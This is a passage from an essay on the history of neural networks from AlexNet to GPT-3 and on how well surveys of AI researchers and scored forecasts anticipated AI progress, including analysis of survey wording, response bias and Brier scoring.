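The few researchers who stayed with neural networks in the 1970s mostly worked closer to psychology and neuroscience. They had an argument from the brain that did not depend on how well any program worked. Olazaran recounts how Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made it in 1982. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, and a person recognises a face in a few hundred, so the brain must recognise it in fewer than about a hundred successive steps. AI programs of the time needed millions. The brain can do this only if a great many neurons work at once. This is a strong argument that some network of simple units can recognise faces, but it doesn't show that people could build and train one.

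Backpropagation partly answered that question in 1986. In the 1990s banks used Yann LeCun's networks to read cheques, and at one point the networks read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI. But the networks did badly on larger and more complex images, and researchers lost interest for the second time.

Koch and Peterson say neural networks were unattractive because backpropagation can settle on weights that are far from the best ones, so training took several attempts and a lot of fiddling. Training was also slow on ordinary processors, and custom parallel chips were too expensive. Support vector machines, which became popular in the mid-1990s, were much easier to trust. They separate two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. There is a single best boundary, and a computer can reliably find it.

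Support vector machines also came with a theory. Vladimir Vapnik, a Soviet mathematician who had moved to Bell Labs, linked a method's accuracy on new examples to its simplicity. Roughly, a model with few adjustable numbers, or parameters, can't memorise its examples, so if it fits them it has probably learned something general. By the crudest version of this standard, AlexNet should have failed on new images, because it had about 43 parameters for each of its roughly 1.4 million training images. Researchers also liked to plot accuracy against the number of training examples, which favoured methods that learned from little data.

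In the 2000s, a researcher could have low expectations of neural networks without ever having trained one. Hinton told VentureBeat in 2022 that as recently as 2007 "it wasn't appropriate to have two papers on deep learning at a conference".

### How a method can win without a theory

Koch and Peterson argue that neural networks could come back because AI researchers had changed how they settled arguments. In its first decades the field had no common test. McCarthy thought the highest form of intelligence was logical reasoning, while Minsky thought intelligence came from the interaction of many limited modules. Neither could show the other was wrong, and McCarthy left to found his own school at Stanford. Researchers impressed funders with programs that solved toy problems, such as small puzzles or tasks in a world made of blocks.

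In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed a speech recognition competition, with a grant for the team whose program correctly transcribed the most words from recordings it had never processed before. The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University used rules, and the company BBN used a hidden Markov model, which works out the most probable words from statistics of recorded speech. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN won narrowly. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical model beat the rules decisively. Researchers could accept this result without accepting BBN's view of language or any view of intelligence.

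If Koch and Peterson are right, a method can take over a field even when the field's theories give no reason to expect it. But the scores were little help in predicting this early on. In the 1990s and 2000s, when data was scarce and computers were slow, the main machine learning methods were all reasonably competitive in accuracy. Scores on one dataset don't show which method would gain most from a dataset a hundred times as large.

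### ImageNet and the 2012 result

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who moved to Princeton in 2007, set out to build a dataset of images that included every kind of object people commonly encounter. She had already collected a much smaller set of 9,000 labelled images and found that vision programs did better when they trained on more varied examples. A few months into the project, a mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far" and should grow with her field instead of leaping so far ahead of it.

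According to Understanding AI, the work was nearly impossible because Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to choose and label the images. They cut this to two years by using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The finished dataset, ImageNet, had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories, and three people had looked at each image.

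ImageNet attracted little attention when Li published it in 2009, and the conference gave her a poster instead of a talk. She then turned part of the dataset, with 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories, into an annual competition. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011. The second winner was barely better than the first, and Li started to wonder whether her critics had been right.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition, which allowed five guesses per image. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Li was incredulous, because she and most of her colleagues had thought of the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". When Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence, LeCun stood up in the audience and called it proof.

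AlexNet's design was about twenty years old, but LeCun couldn't have built the network in the early 1990s because no chip was fast enough and nobody had enough labelled images. Krizhevsky and Sutskever used two Nvidia graphics processors, each with 512 small processing units, which trained the network hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. On a machine 200 times slower, a week-long run would take nearly four years. A network that large also needs a great many examples. The first two competitions suggest that the images were of limited use for training support vector machines.

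The people who supplied these parts expected different things. Li expected more data to help, but she was hardly thinking about neural networks. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, hoped that scientists would use his processors for jobs like weather simulation and oil exploration. Hinton believed in neural networks, but for most of his career he had neither the data nor the computing power to show that they worked.

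One reader commented on the Understanding AI article that the conventional wisdom had been right, since the parts worked only in combination. This is a fair defence of anyone who had tried a small network on a small dataset and got poor results, but not of those who were sure that Li's images would be wasted, because they hadn't seen what any method could do with so many images.

### What Hinton knew

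In 2022 Hinton told VentureBeat that he had always known the deep learning revolution was coming. "We managed to show that what we had believed all along was correct," he said. LeCun said he had had "very little doubt" that techniques like theirs would eventually catch on.

Hinton's career supports his account, despite the risk of hindsight bias. He chose neural networks in the 1970s, when he had trouble finding a university that would let him study them. In the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton also wrote that their experiments suggested the results would improve simply by waiting for faster graphics processors and bigger datasets, though they were still many orders of magnitude short of the human visual system.

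Several of the successes still surprised him. In 2009 his group used Nvidia's processors to train a network to recognise speech, and the results were better than he had expected. He told a thousand machine learning researchers to buy the cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one, but it refused. Neural networks made great progress in machine translation in 2014, which he had thought would take "many more years". By 2017 he was complaining to MIT Technology Review that most conferences consisted of minor variations on existing work, and he was developing a different way to organise networks that he called capsules.

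Hinton expected neural networks to succeed, but probably not so quickly. He later also moved up his estimate of when machines would become more intelligent than people. The claim that someone "always knew" is also hard to disprove if it doesn't include a date. Someone who believed in neural networks from 1975 would have been equally vindicated by a breakthrough in 1990 or 2040.

### Why other experts were surprised

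Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at UCLA, looked at the surprise from outside the field of neural networks. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (Darwiche, 2017) distinguishes two ways to make a computer find, say, a cat in a photograph. The model-based approach gives the computer knowledge about cats and has it reason with that knowledge. The function-based approach, which neural networks use, treats the task as curve fitting, with the pixels as the input and the label as the output.

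Most AI researchers worked on models and reasoning, and they were surprised that curve fitting did better on some tasks. Machine learning researchers were surprised too, because neural networks were only one of many approaches they used. Textbooks had explained for decades that a network could represent any relationship between inputs and outputs. But nobody knew whether the relationship between a photograph and its label was simple enough for a network of practical size, or whether there was enough data and computing power to find it. Darwiche concludes that the field had learned more about the tasks than about neural networks.

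If this is right, practical bias doesn't explain the surprise of the model-based researchers very well. They had a theory about what it takes to recognise a cat, and a program that recognised cats without any knowledge of them contradicted it. They could have made this mistake even if they had never watched a neural network fail.

Darwiche also thought that part of the success came from lower standards. Early researchers judged a translation program by how far it fell short of 100%, because governments wanted to use it for intelligence work and a mistake could cause a political crisis. Someone who opens a web page in a language they can't read is happy with anything much better than nothing. As a harder test, he asked whether deep learning could answer a set of middle-school science questions as well as a competent pupil. Two years later Aristo, a program from the Allen Institute for AI that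 relied heavily on language models, answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions that had no diagrams on an eighth-grade science exam.

In a footnote, Darwiche repeats a remark by a colleague, Mike Wellman, that has held up better than Darwiche's own doubts. Wellman told him that if deep learning's success was so surprising, it should remind researchers that AI can advance suddenly and that they should be prepared.

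### The bet on scale

After 2012, few people doubted that neural networks could recognise images. The debate was now about how much more they could do if researchers simply made them larger.

Sceptics could point to earlier symbolic programs, which had solved small problems and then failed on bigger ones because the number of possibilities multiplied with each step. In a game with ten possible moves at every turn, a program has to consider 1,000 sequences to look three turns ahead and 10 billion to look ten turns ahead. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, called the belief that success on toy problems would lead to general intelligence "the fallacy of the first step". A month after AlexNet's win, the psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar point, saying that Hinton had built a better ladder but that a better ladder wouldn't necessarily get anyone to the moon.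 In 2017 MIT Technology Review asked whether researchers had "wrung nearly all we can out of backprop".

A few groups expected much more progress. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found that errors in translation, speech recognition and image recognition fell predictably as the training data grew. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. OpenAI, which Sutskever had co-founded, made the largest bet.

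In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. The team trained models with from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters. When neither data nor training time was the limit, the loss followed L(N) = (N꜀/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and N꜀ is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5%, and multiplying it by 100 lowers the loss by about 30%. The team found similar laws for data and computing power, and no sign that the curves were about to flatten.

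Few people foresaw how much progress would come from scale, partly because doubling a model's size improves it only slightly. If doubling a translation model lowers its loss by 5%, a researcher who can't afford a larger increase will probably do better by fixing the model's word order. The case for scale was visible mainly to people who plotted results for models of many sizes on a logarithmic axis, and only a few companies could afford to act on it.

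GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. It could do tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for if the prompt included a few examples. It got every two-digit addition in a test right, while a version with 13 billion parameters got only about half right. The scaling laws predicted a lower loss but could not predict when a model would learn to add, so even people who trusted them had reason to be surprised by what GPT-3 could do.

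LeCun had great faith in neural networks, but he still doubted that scaling up language models would lead to intelligence. He compared the attempt to building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the moon. Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". Both men may still be right that human-level intelligence needs something else. But later FrontierMath scores show that anyone who took them to mean language models were close to their limits was badly wrong.

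### Believers in methods that failed

Journalists interview Hinton, LeCun and Li because they turned out to be right, so these interviews can make it seem that a determined researcher with good judgement could have foreseen that neural networks would work. Denicoff told Olazaran that he had lost count of the researchers who claimed they would have succeeded with one more year or "just one more million dollars", and histories of AI rarely mention these researchers.

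Suppose 100 groups each work on a different method, every group is convinced that its own will work, and five of them are right. A historian who interviews those five will hear, truthfully, that they believed in their methods all along. The other 95 did too, so a group's conviction doesn't help predict whether its method will work.

Reasons are more useful than conviction because other people can check them in advance. Anyone could have read Feldman and Ballard's point about the speed of neurons in 1982, or Baidu's measurements in 2017. Neither guaranteed success, but a sceptic who knew about them should have been less sure. Hinton's confidence turned out well, but it gave outsiders much less to check.

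The selection also depends on when somebody writes the history. Olazaran did his interviews in the United States in 1989, when neural networks were fashionable again, and he wanted to know how the field had come to reject them. A historian in 2005 might have asked why researchers had twice been too optimistic about them.

Koch and Peterson's 45 interviews cover a wider range of people, including some who trained in symbolic AI and critics of deep learning. They also analysed 90,000 AI papers from 1993 to 2018 and found that publications on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while those on rival methods stagnated. They think the rival methods couldn't have made such good use of large datasets and fast chips. They may be right, but few researchers have had a reason to find out, because the safest way to set a benchmark record is to slightly improve the model that currently holds it.

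## What surveys of AI researchers show about their expectations

Surveys can show what a typical AI researcher expected, which interviews with people like Hinton can't, because surveys can question the whole field before the outcome is known. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) identifies 19 surveys, the earliest from 1972, that asked when human-level AI would arrive. The combined estimate in every survey was later than 2030. Most of these estimates fell between 2035 and 2050, but they were getting later in the years just before ChatGPT, and most of those from surveys since 2016 fell between 2040 and 2070.

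### Three early polls

In 1972 Donald Michie, founder of a machine intelligence group at Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. He asked how long it would take to build a computer system as intelligent as an adult human, and let them choose 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years. Hardly anyone chose 5 or 10. The rest were spread over the longer periods, and the median answer was 50 years, or 2022. This was much more cautious than Minsky's 1967 prediction of success within a generation.

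Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of the respondents called the risk negligible, most of the others substantial, and a few overwhelming. This is surprising because the field published so little on the subject. Many of these scientists apparently took the risk seriously when asked, even if they never raised it themselves.

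The most pessimistic poll was taken in 2006 at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer workshop. Attendees voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 41% said it would take more than 50 years, while another 41% said it would never happen. But people who attend an anniversary conference are not a representative sample of the field. Some may also have taken "every aspect" to include emotion or consciousness, in which case "never" was a philosophical opinion that had little to do with research progress.

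In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about an easier milestone, when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2040. Researchers' expectations probably hadn't changed that much in six years. Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups, and 170 of 549 people replied. Of these, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. People who attend such conferences presumably think AGI is achievable. Among the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, the median was 2050. Oren Etzioni, a critic of the survey, ran his own poll in 2016.

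### Asking everyone at the main conferences

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues tried to avoid choosing the experts themselves by writing to every author they could reach from the 2015 NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted in 2016, 352 replied. The survey used a higher standard for HLMI, defining it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave this a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked a wider range of experts almost the same question, and the median answers were 2061 for AI researchers and 2065 for roboticists.

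By this measure Ana, who doubts that HLMI will arrive this century, is more pessimistic than the field. But her view is close to that of researchers who took their first degree in North America. They expected HLMI in 74 years, or 2090, while those who had studied in Asia expected it in 30. Neither years in research nor number of citations predicted a person's date. If dealing with a method's failures every day steadily lowered expectations, we might expect the people who had done it longest to give later dates, and they didn't. This is a weak test, because even the newest respondents were working researchers. Still, practical bias can hardly explain a gap of 44 years between people who publish at the same conferences and presumably struggle with the same programs.

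Three years later Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences and received 296 usable responses. They asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is a lower standard than the one in 2016, so the forecast date should have been earlier. Instead it was 2060, compared with 2058 when the team applied the same method to the 2016 answers. Perhaps researchers had become more pessimistic, but I suspect most pictured something like "human-level AI" and paid little attention to the exact definition.

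The team also asked the 2016 respondents the original question again. Among the 49 whose answers it could match, the forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people this could be chance. The 2019 respondents expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, whereas those in 2016 had said 2059. They were far more hopeful about this language task, where the methods had visibly improved, but not about AI overall.

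AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. From 2023 it wrote to authors from six publication venues, but it kept almost all the questions the same. The fourth survey took place in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the main results. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, gives some of the response rates in the table.

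| Year asked | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance: all tasks | 50% chance: all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 296 | 20% | 2060, for over 90% of tasks | – |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The respondents gave the newest answers in the table half a year before Tier 4 of FrontierMath existed, so those answers don't reflect what researchers thought of the progress since then.

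### Thirteen years in one year

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do all tasks hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. A change this large is evidence that the news in that period surprised researchers, even if none of them said so.

Suppose that in 2022 Ana's colleague Ben gives HLMI a 40% chance of arriving by 2047. He knows he will learn something over the next year. If he already expected the news to take him to 50%, he ought to say 50% now, because he has no reason to wait for news he is counting on. He can only consistently say 40% if the possible changes cancel out, for instance if he thinks he is equally likely to end up at 50% or 30%:

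0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 30% = 40%

If a year's progress matched what a researcher expected, their forecast would stay about the same. Taken together, the 2022 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and the 2023 respondents gave it a 50% chance. Between the surveys, researchers must have learned something that, on average, they had not expected.

This doesn't show that the earlier forecast was unreasonable. Ben thought he had a 50% chance of ending up at 50%, so ending up there doesn't mean he made a mistake. The 2,778 changes of mind also shouldn't be counted as separate mistakes, since everyone was reacting to the same few events. It would look worse if forecasts kept moving in the same direction, because people should be able to learn from their earlier revisions and correct for them. The forecast date moved another five years earlier in 2024,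 but two revisions in the same direction are only weak evidence of a pattern.

The two surveys also reached different people, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the four added venues had similar opinions to those from the original two. Among respondents who were asked to name a year for each probability, the change was too large to plausibly be due to sampling chance (p = 0.0001).

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and these are the obvious candidates for what changed researchers' forecasts. The scaling laws and GPT-3 had already come out in 2020, yet the 2022 survey gave almost exactly the same date as the 2016 survey. If researchers had been extrapolating from the published curves, more of the change should have come by 2022. Instead, it came once they, like everyone else, could talk to the program. This fits practical bias fairly well, but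 it also fits the simpler explanation that GPT-4 was much better than the curves had led anyone to expect.

There may also have been a social effect. Two widely publicised open letters on AI safety appeared in 2023, and an early date for human-level AI probably sounded less eccentric after that. The forecasts for particular tasks give some support to this explanation. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a good high school history essay. In 2023 researchers expected these tasks only one year earlier on average, and they expected 11 of them later. These forecasts had less room to move, because researchers already expected most of the tasks within about ten years. Yet of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, the later respondents put 15 further off than respondents had in 2016. Researchers had come to expect human-level AI sooner even though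 they thought most of these tasks were further off, which would be unlikely if they had learned mainly about particular abilities.

### How the wording changes the answers

In 2023, AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. They gave only a 10% chance for all occupations by 2037. The two even-chance dates are nearly 70 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too.

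Both questions asked when automation would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, so Ana's view that companies are slow to change shouldn't have affected her answer to either. Both also told respondents to ignore jobs where being human is itself the point, such as serving on a jury. But the questions differed in other ways. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to give dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go, so they probably had a job in mind that was hard to automate. People who received the question about tasks did none of this, and the survey told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

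Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. I think the warm-up questions plausibly contributed, though the survey didn't test this with a version that left them out. It also matters that different random groups received the two questions, because no respondent had to give both dates, 2047 and 2116, and notice that they were hard to reconcile.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. The survey asked half of the respondents for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the other half for the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Both questions describe the same curve, so someone who believes there is a 50% chance within 20 years should say so in response to either. In 2023, the researchers who were given fixed years reached 50% after 34 years, while those given fixed probabilities reached it after 17. The headline date of 2047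 combines the answers of these two groups, which were about 2057 and about 2040.

Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019, when asking about fixed probabilities made timelines 57% shorter. This may be because people who are asked about the next 50 years take that to be a normal length of time to consider. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in forecasting research about which form of question gives better predictions, so in 2016 they averaged the two.

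We can still compare one year with another if the questions stay the same. The longer of the two answers in 2023 was 34 years, which was still shorter than the combined answer of 37 years in 2022. But the wording of a question can move the date by more than ChatGPT did, so any single year quoted from these surveys partly reflects how the question was asked, as well as what researchers expect.

### Progress in one's own subfield

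Researchers may know how quickly their own area is moving even if they don't know when machines will do everything. The AI Impacts surveys therefore asked them which area they had worked in longest, and how much of the distance to human level it had covered since they started. If an area has covered a fraction f of the distance in t years and continues at the same speed, it needs another t(1 − f)/f years. Suppose a researcher has worked on translation for eight years and thinks the field has covered 30% of the distance. It would then need another 8 × 0.7/0.3 years, or about 19.

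The median projection in 2023 was also 19 years. When asked directly, researchers gave 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. What they said about their own areas is therefore fairly close to their direct answer about tasks, but far from their answer about occupations.

The comparison is rough. HLMI requires every area to reach human level, and if the median area needs 19 years, half of them need longer, which should push the date for HLMI later. But the calculation also assumes a constant speed, and 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, while only 17% said it had been slower. That should push the date earlier, and nobody can say which error is larger.

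In an older informal poll, the economist Robin Hanson asked a few experienced AI researchers how far their subfields had come in the previous 20 years. They typically said 5% to 10% of the way to human level. At that rate, reaching human level would take another 180 to 380 years, but surveys from about the same time gave dates for human-level AI around the middle of this century. This mismatch led AI Impacts to ask whether the surveys reflected what researchers knew from their own work.

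If practical bias were strong, researchers should be gloomier about their own subfield, where they know the failures, than about AI in general. Hanson's figures fit this, but the 2023 figures do not. The bias may have weakened once deep learning made daily work more encouraging. But the difference may also come from the samples, since Hanson asked a handful of acquaintances who had worked in AI for decades, while many of the people in the larger surveys had started recently (the median career in 2016 was six years) and had only seen the field during a boom.

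### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

Julian Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. It asked 480 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with various controversial statements. Unusually, it also asked them to guess how many of their colleagues agreed.

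Only 17% of respondents agreed that scaling up existing techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree.

The statement is a strong one, and the 83% who didn't agree with it could still have expected a great deal from models larger than GPT-3. Many of them also thought the technology was important, since 73% of respondents agreed that automation by AI could plausibly lead to revolutionary changes in society this century.

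Researchers who doubted scaling in this survey were probably sincere. They answered in confidence and thought almost half of their colleagues already believed in it, so they had little reason to hide such a belief for fear of seeming naive. The gap therefore counts against the explanation that few researchers seemed to expect what happened next because those who believed in scale kept quiet. We can't extend this conclusion to 2012 or 2017, when belief in scaling was rarer and may have been more embarrassing.

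Researchers may have overestimated their colleagues' faith in very large models because they judged it by what they read. A few companies were publishing impressive papers about these models, while linguists who thought the approach would stop improving had less to announce. The same survey found that researchers underestimated how many of their colleagues thought linguistic structure was important. An outsider who asked one of these researchers what the field believed would therefore have received a misleading answer, and a researcher who relied on her own impression could have misjudged whether she was in the minority.

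Later surveys suggest that doubts about scaling outlasted ChatGPT. In a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, that an AAAI panel reported in 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Someone could hold that view and still expect human-level AI in 2042, because 17 years is plenty of time for a new idea. It is also unclear what counts as scaling a current approach, since by then companies were training models to reason step by step as well as making them larger.

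Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an online poll by Cybernews in October 2026. Of 103 researchers, 52.4% thought that AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough. But 22.3% said AGI already existed, so at least three of them did not also say that current methods were enough. A poll this small, by a news outlet, shouldn't count for much, but it shows that the meaning of "AGI" is still unsettled.

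### Who answers and who doesn't

Most researchers invited to take these surveys don't respond. The response rate to the AI Impacts surveys fell from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024, while the number of invitations rose from 1,634 to 19,874. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys on various subjects, which found a median response rate of 26% and suggests that about 10% is normal when a survey goes to more than 20,000 people. The low rate is therefore not a sign that the survey was badly run, but the views of the 90% who didn't respond are still unknown.

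Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. The concern is reasonable, because people who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. Grace, who has an interest in defending her own survey, replies that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". She also notes that respondents were paid, which should attract people who don't care about the subject, and that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so hardly anyone quit over the questions about extinction.

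Her best reply draws on the answers of people who had hardly thought about the matter. The survey asked how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and only 10.3% said it was a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it a little or very little, the median probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%, the same as for the whole group, so worried enthusiasts can't have produced that number. The predicted dates could still be biased, since someone who rarely thinks about extinction might answer surveys because he is excited about AI.

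The known biases probably make the forecast dates later than a perfect sample would give. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average, and they expect HLMI sooner. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably had too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. This is a serious gap in the evidence on surprise, because the people least likely to receive the questionnaire are those who could test the newest models months before everyone else.

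### What a median conceals

In the 2024 survey the median probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The commentator Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that researchers disagree widely about the danger. In a survey from December 2024, apparently the same one, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. The 10% is the midpoint of these widely spread estimates, not a view that most researchers share.

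The spread also makes it misleading to divide researchers into optimists and pessimists. In 2023, 68% thought that good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

The way the organisers combine answers creates another problem for the estimated dates. Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance in 10 years, 50% in 30 and 90% in 80. The AI Impacts team fits a smooth curve through each respondent's points and then averages the curves. If one researcher is sure that HLMI will arrive in the 2030s and another is sure that it will arrive in the 2090s, the average of their probabilities is 50% from 2040 until 2090. The survey could report any year in that period as the date of an even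 chance, though both researchers are certain that HLMI will not arrive then.

The fitted curves also always reach 100% eventually, as Zhang and colleagues note, so they can't represent the view that HLMI may never arrive. At AI@50, "never" was the joint most popular answer. It was probably less common among machine learning researchers in 2023, but the fitted curves can't show how much less common because they turn "never" into a late date.

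AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the range of individual answers alongside the average. With less confidence, it also recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations into a single forecast, which would give a date between the two. In 2023, that would have made the headline date later than 2047. I'm less sure this second change is an improvement. It would stop people from quoting only the earlier date, but averaging two contradictory answers doesn't show which one the researchers would keep if they had to choose.

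### The objection to asking for dates

A team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in 2024 and objected to asking them for predictions. The team argued that this hides how uncertain researchers are, because someone who has no idea still has to give a number, which then looks like knowledge. But AI Impacts notes that only 4% of the people the team contacted replied, and that the team doesn't appear to have reported any attempt to measure how respondents differed from those who didn't reply.

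Portfolio reports that just 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main concern in response to the UCL team's open questions. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance when asked and still spend more time worrying about fake videos. But it suggests that most researchers didn't have extinction foremost in mind before a survey asked them how likely it was.

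Even the people who run the surveys accept much of the objection. Grace and colleagues write that their respondents are experts in AI research but may not be skilled forecasters. Their report on the 2016 survey cites a long study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They hoped AI researchers would do better, because progress in many technologies is quite regular over long periods and researchers could use those trends. The answers about occupations suggest that many researchers don't use them.

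Grace replies that policy depends on guesses about the future anyway. A government that decides not to regulate AI is betting that the risk is small or distant, even if it never writes down a probability. She thinks thousands of fairly well-informed guesses are better than one unexamined guess. She also argues that unreliable answers can still refute a confident claim. People used to say that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys showed that this was false, whatever the true risk is.

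I find this convincing for risk and less so for dates. Researchers can tell us they are worried just by reporting their own state of mind, but they can only tell us when they expected human-level AI if they had an expectation. A group whose answer is 2040 or 2057 depending on the phrasing of the question may not have had much of one. Many researchers may therefore have been surprised in 2023 because they were thinking seriously about a schedule for the first time, rather than because machines were ahead of it.

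## How scored forecasts compare with what happened

We can check a forecast of next year's benchmark scores within a year, but we can't yet check a survey answer that puts human-level AI in 2047. There are now enough of these short-term forecasts to see whether people tend to expect too little or too much of AI. Many of the forecasters weren't AI researchers, so their mistakes are only limited evidence about the field.

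### Working out a Brier score

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score. The forecaster gives each event a probability p, and the outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average of (p − o)² over all the events, so a lower score is better.

Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 survey of AI researchers this way, by judging which of 32 milestones had become feasible 5.5 years after the survey. Three of them show how the sum works:

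- Winning the World Series of Poker. The median researcher gave this 90%, and AI did it: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- Folding laundry as well as a person. The researchers gave this 50%, and AI couldn't do it: (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25.
- Writing Python code for algorithms such as quicksort. The researchers gave this 10%, and AI did it: (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.

The average penalty is 1.07 ÷ 3, or about 0.36. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% each time would have scored 0.25, so the researchers did worse than chance on these three questions. Most of the total penalty comes from the Python question. If they had given it 30% instead of 10%, its penalty would have been 0.49 and the average exactly 0.25.

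(The 10% is a little unfair to them. They gave Python a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, and Levermore rounded down. A straight line between those points gives 24% at 5.5 years.)

A forecaster can't expect to gain by exaggerating. If Ana believes an event has a 70% chance and says so, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound more confident, her expected penalty rises to 0.25.

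### Why good forecasters are sometimes surprised

Suppose Ana lists 30 milestones and gives each a 20% chance of arriving within five years. If she is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events she gives a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, about six of them should arrive within five years. A journalist could write an article about those six, all of which Ana had called unlikely, even though she made no mistake. If the milestones are independent, between two and ten will arrive within five years about 96% of the time.

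The milestones may not be independent. A language model that gets better at predicting text may get better at translation, trivia and code at the same time. In the extreme case, all 30 milestones depend on a single breakthrough with a 20% chance of happening. The average number that arrive early is still six, but the actual number is either 30 or zero.

How harshly we should judge Ana depends partly on whether the milestones are independent. A critic might think each one had a 50% chance of arriving early, rather than Ana's 20%. If the milestones are independent and 15 of the 30 arrive early, that result is about 800 times as likely on the critic's view as on Ana's. If they all depend on one breakthrough and it comes, all 30 arrive early, but that result is only 2.5 times as likely on the critic's view. It is therefore much weaker evidence against Ana, even though twice as many milestones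 arrived early. The language milestones of 2022 and 2023 were probably closer to this second case, because a few large models reached most of them.

### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate forecasts. The 60 to 70 participants were mostly experienced forecasters with no special background in AI. They predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be in June of each of the next four years. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from high school mathematics competitions. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from school to professional level. The other two test how well programs recognise images and video.

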